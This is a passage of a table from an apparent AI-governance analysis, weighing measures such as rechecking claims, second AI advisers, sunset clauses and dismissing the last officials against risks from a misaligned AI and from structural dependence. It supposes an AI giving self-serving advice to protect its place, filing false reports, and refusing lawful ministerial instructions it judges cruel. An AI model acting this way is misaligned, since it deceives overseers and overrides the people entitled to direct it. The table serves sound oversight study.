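| Keep 300 officials who recheck a sample of claims | Yes: they can catch false reports | Yes: they can take work back | Both |
| Give parliament its own economists and an AI adviser from another developer | Yes: a second estimate can expose a biased one | Yes: reform no longer depends on the agency's advice | Both |
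| Compare the AI's estimates for reforms that do and do not threaten its place | Yes: a difference suggests self-serving advice | Little use: honest estimates leave the disability test unchanged | Agent-centric only |
| Require the supplier to report failed alignment tests | Yes: the agency can reject a faulty system | Little use: a sound system creates the same dependence | Agent-centric only |
| Credit the agency with the tax its officials pay | No effect on the AI's goals | Yes: it slows replacement | Structural only |
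| Make the spending law expire after five years | No effect on the AI's goals | Yes: parliament has to reconsider it | Structural only |
| Use one well-tested AI system in every department | Yes: auditors have less to check | No: changing one department means changing them all | They conflict |
| Let the AI refuse lawful instructions that it judges cruel | No: it could override ministers for bad reasons | Perhaps: it would replace some of the officials' discretion | They conflict |
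| Dismiss the last officials once the AI passes its tests | Acceptable if the tests are reliable | No: nobody could take the work back | They conflict |
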